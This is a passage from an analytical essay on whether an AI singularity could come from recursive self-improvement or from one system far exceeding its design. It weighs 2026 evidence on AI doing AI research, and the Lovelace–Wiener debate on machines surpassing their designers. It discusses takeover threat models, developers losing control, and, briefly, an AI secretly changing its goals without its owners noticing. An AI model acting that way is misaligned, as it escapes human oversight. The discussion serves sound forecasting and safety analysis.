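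Walsh adds the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's term for his view that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step. Walsh also points to computational complexity. Some problems are so hard that even exponentially improving computers can't solve them, and there are others that no computer can solve. But people face the same barriers, so these limits do little to keep a machine from far surpassing people.

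Hutter asks whether intelligence has a maximum. He and Shane Legg defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and their measure gives every agent a score between zero and one. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, but machines could get ever closer to it. A maximum would rule out an explosion in a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, since anyone can learn to play perfectly. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it takes far too much computation, so players could keep improving for a very long time.

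A maximum level of intelligence would prevent an explosion only if people were already near it. Hutter can't exclude this but doubts it, and sees no good argument that humans are that close. He adds that even a tiny lead near the maximum might decide who ends up with power.

None of these objections shows that an intelligence explosion is impossible, and Thorstad does not say they do. He argues that such fast and sustained growth would be extraordinary, so its defenders need strong evidence, and that Chalmers and Bostrom did not supply it. This is a fair verdict on what they wrote in 2010 and 2014. Walsh draws a different conclusion from his own objections. In 2016 he still expected machines of superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but he thought people might have to program much of that intelligence "painfully" themselves. If he is right, the recursive route fails but superhuman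 machines still arrive, which leaves the single-system route open.

### How much AI research AI does in 2026

The feedback from AI to AI research was mostly hypothetical when Thorstad wrote, but it no longer is. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examined internal messages and documents and graded the work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). AI "leads" at AL4, meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, meaning that AI at least did large portions of it under close direction, but none was at AL5.

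If Claude leads a quarter of the tasks but everyone still waits for the other three-quarters, research may go hardly any faster. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, instead estimated the speed-up from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled what each researcher gets done. Some of his colleagues disagree. Staff surveys are also a poor guide to the speed-up. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on one in an earlier risk report, partly because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

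The strongest evidence comes from METR's 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, published on November 5. Since October 2025, scores on an index of many benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR called this figure uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts that a hiring spree or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

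Anthropic's staff thought its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, yet the models were improving only about twice as fast. Exaggeration probably explains some of that gap, and some of it is consistent with bottlenecks. However, METR found no convincing evidence of bottlenecks big enough to slow progress over the next year.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant acceleration of its research overall, according to its October safety report on its model Gemini 4 Argon. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but people still had to edit about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of Gemini's abilities had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. This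 increase of about 30% in the monthly rate was not statistically significant, so the data don't show an acceleration, but they don't rule out a modest one. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

At the end of November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited the company's faster progress to advances in recursive self-improvement, in an interview described in Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. This is hard to reconcile with DeepMind's October report, unless a lot changed in two months. He may have been using the term loosely to mean AI that helps develop the next model while people stay in charge. The report deserves more weight for the period it covers, because he gave no numbers to support his remark and the report does.

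This is weaker evidence about r than the headlines suggest. Rodriguez describes Anthropic's scores as following a line that suddenly becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. A single bend like this could be a one-off gain from good coding agents. For r to be above 1, the line would have to keep getting steeper as the models improve. A bend may also have causes unrelated to AI doing research. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, found an earlier bend on three of four measures when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the others on those three measures, and there was no acceleration on the fourth.

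Still, the evidence increasingly points to acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. For an October report, the firm Gladstone AI consulted specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who expected it in three to 12 months. Davidson thinks capabilities could increase a thousandfold within a year. These forecasts come largely from people who work on AI or worry about it, and they assume that the human share of the work will keep shrinking as quickly as it has so far. That share includes choosing research directions and working out why a training run has gone wrong, and in October DeepMind still found people essential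 for both.

### What the designers have to intend

Chalmers and Hutter both think that if anything stops an intelligence explosion, it will most likely be a lack of will to continue. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for regulation and a broader slowdown, while President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax". The same month Ro Khanna, a member of the US House of Representatives, announced a bill to ban self-improving AI. Anthropic had already said in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause development, according to The Decoder. When Chalmers discussed prevention with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not attempt it, because a foreign power might then get there first.

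Whether the process continues also depends on the machines' motives. An AI+ system might decline to create a successor because its designers built it to decline, or because it saw that a successor would not be in its interests. One system that greatly valued making better systems might be enough to keep the process going, but only if it came first, because otherwise other AI+ systems could restrain it.

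So Chalmers's argument depends on designers who want a more intelligent machine and succeed in making one. No machine has to turn out better than its designer intended. By Duff's test, a laboratory that starts a recursive process to get a superintelligence intends the result, even if nobody could have designed the final system or can understand it, and even if people then lose control of it.

A recursive process can also involve overshoot. If a laboratory wants a slightly better programming assistant and lets the current one work on it unsupervised, a long series of redesigns might end in a superintelligence that nobody intended. But the argument doesn't require overshoot. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. If that system arrives on time and designs a better one, and the series continues until it reaches superintelligence, every system in it may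 be exactly as capable as its makers intended.

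## The argument from one system that far exceeds its design

On the single-system route, one build has to cover the distance that the recursive route covers in many generations. No writer seems to have set this out as an argument with premises. The version here is a reconstruction from claims that several authors made for other purposes, often while defending an intelligence explosion:

1. Developers can deliberately run a process whose product they do not specify.
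2. The product's abilities can exceed what the developers aimed at.
3. The excess can be large enough, in one build, to reach superintelligence.
4. Such a system would bring about a singularity before its developers could limit it.

If all four are true, a singularity does not require repeated redesign by machines.

Premise 1 draws on Chalmers, who counts artificial evolution and machine learning among the ways to make AI. In both, people choose a process and a test, and the process produces the finished design. Scientific American's *Is AI Dangerous* goes further and suggests that people may be unable to engineer a strong AI step by step, and might instead create the general conditions from which one emerges. Its example is the internet, which nobody built to be intelligent, so only the general idea applies here. Premise 2 comes from Vinge's surprised researchers, and Claude Mythos Preview's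 skill at computer security is probably a real example. The reasons for premise 3 come mainly from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Premise 4 is also Bostrom's. Brundage's *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015) summarises him as holding that a single project might get far enough ahead of the others to achieve its goals on a global scale.

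The conclusion is only that such a singularity is possible. Its likelihood depends on all four premises together, because each one assumes those before it. If each premise had a 50% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all four are true would be 1 in 16. Premise 3 is the boldest claim of the four.

### What happens inside one build

A build here means that people design one system once and then train it. The system changes enormously during training, but people chose the procedure that changes it, and that procedure does not improve as the system does. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero is a clear example. It started with only the rules of Go, chess or shogi, practised against itself, and reached a superhuman level at each game in less than 24 hours, without any machine redesigning it.

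Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, warns against reading too much into that day of practice, because decades of work on hardware and algorithms came before it. AlphaZero's ability also rose steeply only during training, and the finished program was a moderate advance on earlier ones. It won 28 of 100 games against the chess program Stockfish and drew the other 72. Premise 3 requires a finished system far beyond existing ones, because developers base their aims largely on what existing systems can do. AlphaZero also didn't exceed its designers' aims, since DeepMind presumably wanted it to be superhuman.

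### Reasons to expect a large leap

Bostrom treats the speed at which a system improves as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Recalcitrance is how hard an AI system is to improve. According to Grace's (2014) summary in *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom thinks recalcitrance could be very low if researchers find one last key insight when much else is ready. A machine may do almost nothing until its last essential part is added, and then it may do everything its builders hoped for and more.

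One participant in the online discussion of *Superintelligence 6* replied that this is conceivable but rarely happens on a large scale, and that it isn't specific to intelligence. The same argument would predict sudden success for any unfinished project. This is a good objection because Bostrom's reasoning doesn't show how to tell which projects are missing only one part.

Bostrom also considers a system that performs as well as the better of two methods. Suppose an established method scores 50 and gains a point a month, while a newer one scores 10 and doubles every month. The system's score goes from 50 to 51 to 52, then jumps to 80 when the newer method overtakes the established one. Developers who watched only the overall score would have expected 53. The same participant complained that cases like this show how people might mistake an easy problem for a hard one, but not that the problem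 suddenly becomes easier. The single-system route requires only that mistake, because developers who underestimate a method will aim too low.

A leap could also come from computing power that already exists. Yudkowsky expects that an AI with a better method could make large gains on processors it can rent or buy, without waiting for new chip factories. He worries about an "incautious group" that gets excited by early results and runs a promising design on a hundred thousand times as much computing power. Similarly, Bostrom argues that an AI that learned to read well could quickly absorb everything on the internet.

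The difficulty with both ideas is that developers would probably have used these resources already. A participant in the discussion asked why a human-level AI that could read very fast would not have read most of the internet on the way to that level. The objection fits today's language models, which learn from vast amounts of text long before they approach human ability, so a more capable system would not find a large store of unread text. Spare computing power is a more serious possibility. Companies rarely leave it idle, but if somebody found a method that needed a small fraction of the usual amount, the data centres built for the old methods could run the new one on an enormous scale.

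Even then, more computing power might not help much. Brundage quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suspects that intelligence may run into a wall of exponentially growing complexity and notes that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people without being superintelligent. Bostrom's defenders can partly answer this by arguing that a machine that thought only as well as a person would also have a machine's speed and memory, and so would surpass people at once. That advantage is real, but it is closer to what Vinge called weak superhumanity than to a better kind of mind.

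### The distance between chimpanzees and humans

The most familiar evidence for a large leap in intelligence comes from comparing humans with chimpanzees. Human brains are only about four times the size, yet humans have been to the Moon. Yudkowsky infers that great gains in intelligence do not require exponentially more hardware, and that most of the difference comes from better algorithms.

He also argues that the gains were not tailing off. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking had been worth little, evolution would have kept the energy saving, and brains would have shrunk as they became more efficient. Brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Yudkowsky concedes that we can infer very little from this about how large the returns were.

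A rival explanation is that humans surpassed other species through culture. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson cites Joseph Henrich's view that small genetic differences mattered mainly because they let people pass on knowledge. Once people could accumulate knowledge over generations, they advanced much faster than other species. On this account, the Moon landing was the work of millions of people over centuries, so it is poor evidence about what a slightly better individual mind can do.

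Yudkowsky imagines an opponent who argues that chimpanzees able to transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still never understand linear algebra, so individual intelligence must matter. He also suggests that humans may be barely across the threshold for sharing knowledge, since they cannot copy a complete skill from one head to another as machines could. But he acknowledges that the first 1% of such sharing might be worth more than the remaining 99%. A new AI system starts with much of the gain from culture, because its training data contain what people have written down.

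AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* raises a further objection through an analogy. In a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, some reach hundreds of miles an hour while others barely move. An amateur whose home-made car reaches two miles an hour shouldn't conclude that it will soon reach hundreds. A slow rocket car may need only an afternoon's work on its fuel tank, but an amateur starting from nothing may need two centuries. Similarly, chimpanzees may be close to humans because evolution had already built nearly all the machinery they share. The step from chimpanzee-level to human-level AI would be as short only if AI developers had that machinery too.

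The chimpanzee comparison also covers the wrong range of intelligence for 2026, because it concerns the rise to the human level, and premise 3 now depends on what lies above that level. Even a second leap as large as the one from chimpanzees to humans would fall short of Chalmers's standard, which is a system as far above humans as humans are above mice.

*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, an essay on an AI safety forum, addresses the range near the top of human ability. The essay argues that Einstein's brain had no more training than other physicists' brains and only slightly different settings. Yet in 1905, while working full-time in a patent office, he introduced light quanta and special relativity and explained Brownian motion. The essay infers that, near this level, small changes in a mind can greatly change what it achieves. This is close to a direct defence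 of premise 3, because it does not rely on machines that improve themselves.

Readers of the essay raised two good objections. One is that evolution never selected people for abstract physics, so it may have left easy improvements unmade, whereas developers already train AI for abstract reasoning. The other is that Einstein may have achieved so much because he was slightly ahead of everyone else at the frontier, where the first person to understand something gets credit for the discovery. Being first doesn't show that his mind was enormously more powerful than his rivals' minds. Einstein was also human, so he isn't evidence that a small change can take a mind far beyond the human range.

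### Hanson's case for many small innovations

Hanson doubts large leaps because of how software and economies have improved. He debated this with Yudkowsky in a long series of blog posts in 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson begins with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. The nearest real example he knows is Douglas Engelbart's team. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and by 1968 his team could show a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But these tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubts that visiting the future to see a modern computer would have helped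 Engelbart much. Most tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ones.

Hanson thinks the mind is similar. In the notes of his conversation with Open Philanthropy, he describes the brain as many different modules, several of which may take part in a single task. The more modules there are, the less it helps to improve any one. If a thousand modules contributed equally and one became twice as good, the whole would improve by 0.1 per cent. He adds that Google's advances in software gave it a large lead in its own industry, but a small one relative to the world economy.

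Hanson listed factors that affect how far one competitor can pull ahead, including whether a design's quality depends on a few crucial choices. Yudkowsky accepted all of them and added others, among them "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own improvement. Recursivity, together with the way early wins build on themselves, was his main explanation of why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Defenders of the recursive route can give this reply, but it doesn't help defend premise 3, because a leap in a single build involves no rounds of improvement.

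Open Philanthropy's more useful answer to Hanson is that a few insights might produce an AI that learns very quickly how to improve in many areas, even if they don't improve performance in those areas directly. The finished system could be as complicated as Hanson says a mind must be, but its complexity would come from a small set of learning algorithms, so people would not have to invent the thousand modules one at a time.

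The record since then favours Open Philanthropy on this point. A single training method now produces systems that write software, prove theorems and hold conversations, and Mythos Preview's security skills came from training in other things. Since more training can raise many abilities together, it is hard to maintain Hanson's claim, in a 2014 passage that Brundage quotes, that there is no one place to improve intelligence. Hanson has been closer to right about the size of the steps. The sharpest recent accelerations made existing trends two or three times as steep, which is far short of one model jumping past all human ability.

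In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson gives a scenario of sudden takeover by one AI a probability of much less than 1%, because it requires advances that are large and sudden, improve many abilities, and stay secret within one project. Each of these features is rare, and he thinks all three together are rarer still. But this is not an estimate of premise 3, because his scenario also requires the AI to change its goals radically without its owners noticing. A leap to superintelligence could happen without secrecy or any change of goals.

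### Whether intelligence needs long contact with the world

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that even an insect's intelligence consists largely of doing many small things robustly in complicated surroundings. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argues in *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a reply to Chalmers, that intelligence depends on a rich, continual exchange between an agent's senses, its actions and the outside world, so a closed system cannot develop it. He expects superhuman intelligence to emerge only from a network of people, computers and other technologies, which he calls the Global Brain.

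If Heylighen is right, a better algorithm or more chips would not be enough for one build to reach superintelligence. The system would also need experience, which takes time to gain. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* points out that people need about 16 years to develop their full reasoning ability and perhaps 20 more to become a chief hardware designer, and that they learn most from practice and its setbacks.

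One reply is that a machine can learn from people's experience. Text records much of what people have learned from contact with the world, and simulations can supply more experience. AlphaZero needed no body because a computer can simulate chess completely. Loosemore (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, adds that an experiment may be slow only because the experimenters aren't clever enough to find a quicker one. He grants that some processes, such as pregnancy, can't be hurried, but he doesn't think anyone can know in advance which experiments are like that.

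These replies work well for some fields and badly for others. A program can check a proof or run software in seconds, so a system can get years' worth of practice in a short training run. It cannot find out so quickly whether a drug is safe over ten years or how voters will react to a new law. Large leaps therefore remain possible under Heylighen's argument, but they would probably be greatest in mathematics, programming and other work where feedback is fast, and a system with such lopsided abilities would not yet be a superintelligence.

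*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence* finds no informative lower bound on how long AI would need to reach superhuman ability. Premise 3 is therefore still possible, but the lack of a known bound is not a reason to expect a leap. The case for a leap is strongest if somebody finds a learning method so efficient that existing data centres are far larger than it needs. Even then, the evidence supports sudden excellence in some fields better than it supports superintelligence in one build.

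### How the two routes compare

| | Recursive route | Single-system route |
|---|---|---|
| What must be true | Research by machines keeps paying off over many rounds, and somebody keeps the process going | One build produces a very large and broad leap that its developers did not aim at |
| Likely warning | Machines do a growing share of AI research, and each generation arrives sooner or improves more | Perhaps none before training, then unusually fast gains during it or surprising test results |
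| Where developers could stop it | Between generations, while people still approve each new system | Before a large increase in scale, during training, or before release |

The recursive route gives more warning, at least at first, because a laboratory can test each generation before letting it design the next, and outsiders can follow the trend. The warning becomes less useful if later rounds of design take only days.

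With a single system, the developers have no slightly weaker version to learn from. But everything depends on one training run in a place they control, and a run that lasts months gives them time to examine the model. The essay on Einstein recommends that developers monitor how quickly a model improves during training, stop to audit it if the pace is unusual, and then scale up slowly. This would catch a leap that unfolds over weeks and shows up in the tests, but not abilities that nobody thought to test for.

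Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor to illustrate what careful scaling requires. In 1942 Enrico Fermi calculated that his pile of uranium and graphite would sustain a chain reaction between the 56th and 57th layers. His team inserted rods that absorb neutrons, then withdrew one a few inches at a time. The reaction doubled in intensity every two minutes, and they shut it down after 28 minutes. If the pile had been about 0.6% more reactive, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Small steps were safe because Fermi understood his material well enough to know where the threshold was. AI developers can also take small steps, but without that understanding they may not know they are near a threshold until they have crossed it.

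### When an overshooting system starts an intelligence explosion

In a mixed case, people build a system that exceeds their aims, and that system then designs better systems. The first system can exceed its design by much less than if a singularity had to come from that system alone, because it only has to be capable enough for machine-led improvement to sustain itself.

Loosemore argues that the explosion would begin only when a system could understand its own design well enough to qualify for a job in an AI laboratory. An AI that was good enough to run a household might be of no use there. A system that unexpectedly became brilliant at something might therefore start an explosion if that skill was AI research, but not if it was negotiation.

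Yudkowsky thinks the threshold is well below the ultraintelligent machine Good started with. Natural selection cannot write a paper on computer science, yet it produced human intelligence by trying vast numbers of organisms. An AI more efficient than evolution might therefore be enough even if it were less clever than human researchers, especially since it could immediately use each improvement to search for the next. His upper limit for the threshold is an AI equivalent of von Neumann that works faster, and on more lines of research at once, than human researchers ever have. He reasons that if such an AI couldn't build something better than itself, people couldn't either. His median guess is between this AI and an improved version of the tools that automatically make software run faster.

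Developers might cross such a threshold without knowing it. Each new design may combine intelligence and brute-force search in a way nobody has tried, and Yudkowsky argues that any of these combinations could start an explosion. None has so far, so the chance for the next one is small, but the number of attempts keeps growing. He refers to Laplace's rule of succession, under which an event that has failed to happen n times has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening on the next occasion. On the same assumptions, the chance of it happening at least once in the next m occasions is m/(n + m + 1). After 98 harmless designs, the next has a 1% chance of starting an explosion, and the next 99 together have a 50% chance. The rule would give the same figures for anything that has never happened, so they reflect ignorance more than evidence of danger, but they show why a run of harmless designs is better evidence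 about the next one than about all the later ones together.

The "local" explosion that Hanson criticises is also a mixed case. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes his description, in which a small team finds one big innovation in software architecture and applies it to its AI. Hanson's objection to large leaps therefore counts against the start of the mixed case, and Thorstad's doubts about the returns to research count against its continuation. However, the mixed case needs a smaller leap than the pure single-system route and fewer redesigns than a process that starts with weaker machines.

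Whether the single-system route usually turns into the mixed case depends partly on how one defines the two. A superintelligence would by definition be better than people at designing AI, so it could build a successor if it had the means and the motive. The singularity still came by the single-system route if people would have lost the power to predict and control events even without any machine designing another. Later redesigns would not change that classification.

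By that test, the two remain distinct, but the pure form is probably much rarer. Small overshoots should be more common than huge ones, and a system that exceeded its intended ability at AI research could start an explosion long before a system excelled at virtually everything. Heylighen's argument leaves the most room for sudden gains in fields where feedback is easy to get, and these include the programming on which AI research depends. An overshooting system is therefore likely to become useful for building its successor before it becomes a superintelligence.

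The pure single-system route matters most if something blocks the recursive one, but it is only a partial fallback. Some obstacles would block only recursion. For example, each round might have to wait for new chips, or governments might forbid machines to design other machines. Walsh's objection that being good at a task is different from being good at improving at it also applies only to recursion. But if recursion fails because intelligence becomes much harder to increase above the human level, as Bengio suspects it may, a huge leap in one build also becomes less likely.

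Current practice makes the pure form even rarer. Claude already does much of Anthropic's AI research, so if a new model turned out far better than expected, Anthropic would probably be using it to develop its successor within days. The model would count as a pure case only if it reached superintelligence during its own training, or brought about the singularity before anyone used it that way.

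## The objection that a machine does only what was put into it

The single-system route assumes that developers can deliberately run a process whose product they do not specify. An old objection is that a machine only follows its instructions, so everything it does was already in them and it cannot go beyond what its designers gave it.

### Lovelace and Turing

Ada Lovelace stated the objection in 1843, in her notes (reprinted by Classics in the History of Psychology) on the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. To guard against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers, she wrote that it has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It can follow a mathematical analysis, she wrote, but it has "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths".

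Lovelace's limit applies to methods. People must know how to do a task before they can order a machine to do it, but they need not know the result. She explained that the engine could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, provided somebody knew the series of operations. Astronomers, for example, had calculated about 295 coefficients that describe disturbances in the Moon's orbit, but their results agreed exactly for only 101 and differed even in sign for 14. The engine would have removed the most common source of such errors. Her own program for the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions used in many branches of mathematics, needed only 25 operation cards however far the sequence ran, so it could have produced numbers no one had seen.

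Turing (1950) quoted Lovelace's remark along with a comment by the physicist Douglas Hartree, who thought the remark did not rule out a machine that learns. Turing agreed, and added that Lovelace had no evidence to encourage her to believe in such a machine.

Turing also answered two looser versions of the objection. One is that a machine can never do anything really new. He asked who can be certain that their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching. The other is that a machine can never take people by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he calculated too hastily what they would do. This reply is weak on its own, because a surprise caused by his own mistake shows little about the machine. He made a better point when he argued that people find the objection convincing because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows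 everything that follows from it. Turing had also written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one.

Being hard to predict isn't enough to answer Lovelace, since Turing knew exactly how he had ordered that program to work. His better answer is the learning machine. He suggested programming something like a child's mind instead of an adult's, then teaching it, partly through rewards and punishments. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". This may seem paradoxical, because a machine's rules should already determine everything it will do. Turing's solution was that the permanent rules stay the same and determine how the machine changes its lesser, temporary ones, and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of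 the United States. Its builders know how to order the machine to learn without knowing what it will learn.

### How the checkers program learned

Within a decade such a machine existed. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had spent years of his spare time on a program that played checkers (draughts). Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), reported that it could learn to play better than the person who wrote it in 8 or 10 hours of playing time. It chose each move in three steps:

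1. It listed its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies and so on, usually at least three moves deep, and further if pieces were about to be captured.
2. It scored each resulting position by adding up features such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, with each feature multiplied by a weight.
3. It worked backwards from the scores to its best move, on the assumption that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the program.

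Samuel tried two ways of making his checkers program learn. In the first, the program stored the positions it met and the scores its search had given them. When a stored position turned up at the end of a later three-move search, its score already reflected three more moves, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. It gradually discarded positions it never used again. With about 53,000 positions on tape, it played a very good opening but was still only a "rather better-than-average novice".

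In the second, the program changed its own weights. Samuel made it act as two players, Alpha and Beta. At each turn, Alpha compared the score it had given the position after its last move with the score its search now gave. If the old score was +5 and the new one was +12, the old score had been too low, which suggested that the features in Alpha's favour should have more weight and the features against it less. Alpha kept a running record of how well each feature agreed with these corrections, and gave the most weight to those that agreed best. It used 16 features at a time and replaced the least useful with others from a reserve of 22.

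Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. After Alpha had failed to beat Beta three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero so that it would not stay stuck. Alpha played extremely poorly in its first seven games, but by the end of 28 games, people were calling it "a better-than-average player". It still had not learned how to win with two kings against one in a double corner.

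Samuel supplied the rules, the features and the learning procedure. He also fixed the direction of learning by giving a positive score to having more pieces than the opponent. If that score had been negative, he noted, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose.

A footnote in the paper describes another way this careful design could have failed. Alpha learned by making its scores agree with its later scores, and a score that never changes agrees perfectly. The program might therefore have ended up counting the squares on the board, which has nothing to do with playing well. Samuel prevented this by requiring every score to include the count of pieces. He noticed this flaw in his measure of success beforehand, whereas Layzell seems to have learned that his formula rewarded radio receivers only after his experiment produced some.

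### The exchange in *Science*

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, used learning machines like Samuel's to attack the idea that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. He thought this idea gave people false comfort because they inferred from it that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and may be both effective and dangerous as a result. As evidence, he said that checkers programs were markedly better than their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, though Samuel's own figure was lower. Wiener saw originality in the programs' tactics and even in how they weighted their strategy, and concluded that they had escaped the "completely effective control" of the man who made them.

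He also accepted that people may in principle be able to understand anything a machine does, but warned that they may not manage it before the machine has finished, so their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, unsaleable bottles may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A more serious case is a machine that learns from war games when to launch an attack. If the rules for winning the game do not match what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival.

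Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will. Apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". The intentions a machine seems to have are those its programmer specified, or subsidiary ones it derives from them by rules the programmer also specified. He thought anyone who disagreed must believe either that magic exists or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

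Samuel was defending the sentence Wiener had attacked, but the two men were partly arguing about different things. Samuel's claim was about where a machine's instructions and goals come from, while Wiener's was about what people can foresee and whether they can foresee it in time. Both claims can be true of the same machine. The weights in the checkers program resulted entirely from Samuel's rules and the games it played, yet he did not know what they would be. His paper's abstract describes their correct signs and relative sizes as "unknown and unspecified".

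People can also put something into a machine without intending to. For example, in a second series of games, a programming error stopped Beta from taking over Alpha's weights for part of the time.

In his later book *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener came close to drawing the same distinction. He granted that the designer had, in one sense, built the machine's unexpected intelligence into it, but denied that the designer had foreseen all its new habits. If Samuel had foreseen them, Wiener argued, he should have beaten the machine easily, yet he lost to it fairly consistently for a considerable time. These losses prove less than Wiener thought, because Samuel might also have lost to a program that never learned but could examine more moves than he could, even though he would have known all its habits. Wiener also conceded that Samuel was no expert and could win again after a little more instruction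 and practice. The unspecified weights are better evidence for Wiener's claim than the lost games.

Samuel's checkers program, Wiener's main example of a machine that transcended its designer's limitations, fell short of what Samuel wanted rather than exceeding it. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel*, he wanted a program that could beat the world champion. In the early 1960s the program did beat the Connecticut state champion, the fourth-ranked player in the country. But Samuel admitted in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that an improved version still could not outplay the masters.

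Samuel did not change his mind about the danger. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a comment on a 1952 paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) complained that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". Samuel found it ironic that Wiener had not lived to see that these fears were "largely unjustified". But Samuel approved of the 1952 paper, in which Wiener said that the dangers of machines came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings", not from any independent will. A draft of Samuel's (1981) comments called this conclusion "still valid".

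The bottle factory fits that conclusion too, since it has no will and does exactly what its owner programmed it to do. The two men therefore agreed more than their exchange suggests about whether machines have purposes of their own, and differed mainly about how much people should worry. By 1981 Samuel could point to two decades of useful and mostly harmless computers. But few of those computers learned anything, and Wiener had warned about machines that learn and that act faster than people can follow.

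### Which claim the single-system argument needs

Premise 1 of the single-system argument depends on only one part of Wiener's claim, that people can start a process without settling what it will produce. Samuel's program had already met this condition on a small scale. Samuel's claim about the source of a machine's instructions does not count against the premise, because the premise does not require a machine to have a will or break a rule. A system could follow every step of its training procedure and still become a superintelligence that no one had specified. Wiener's point about time is relevant to premise 4, the premise that such a system would bring about a singularity before its developers could limit it.

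A defender of Lovelace could still argue that the process only chooses among things people have supplied. That was largely true of the checkers program. Samuel wrote all 38 features himself and found no satisfactory way for the program to invent new ones. If the list lacked something that masters understand, the program could not have learned it by adjusting the weights. Samuel had tried and failed to define some of the concepts that experts seemed to use.

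But Samuel's 1959 paper also described the alternative of training a randomly connected network through rewards and punishments. He expected this to lead to general-purpose learning machines, though he thought practical ones were a long way off. Today's neural networks are much closer to that alternative than to his checkers program. They form their own features during training, so their developers do not give them a list.

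### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics is a good test of what remains of Lovelace's objection, because she denied that the engine could anticipate mathematical truths. Earlier computer proofs did not test this. In the 1970s, a computer was used to prove the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* lists this proof among the original discoveries owed to computers, and notes that parts of it are too complex for people to check unaided. But people had devised the method and the computer worked through the cases, much as Lovelace had imagined.

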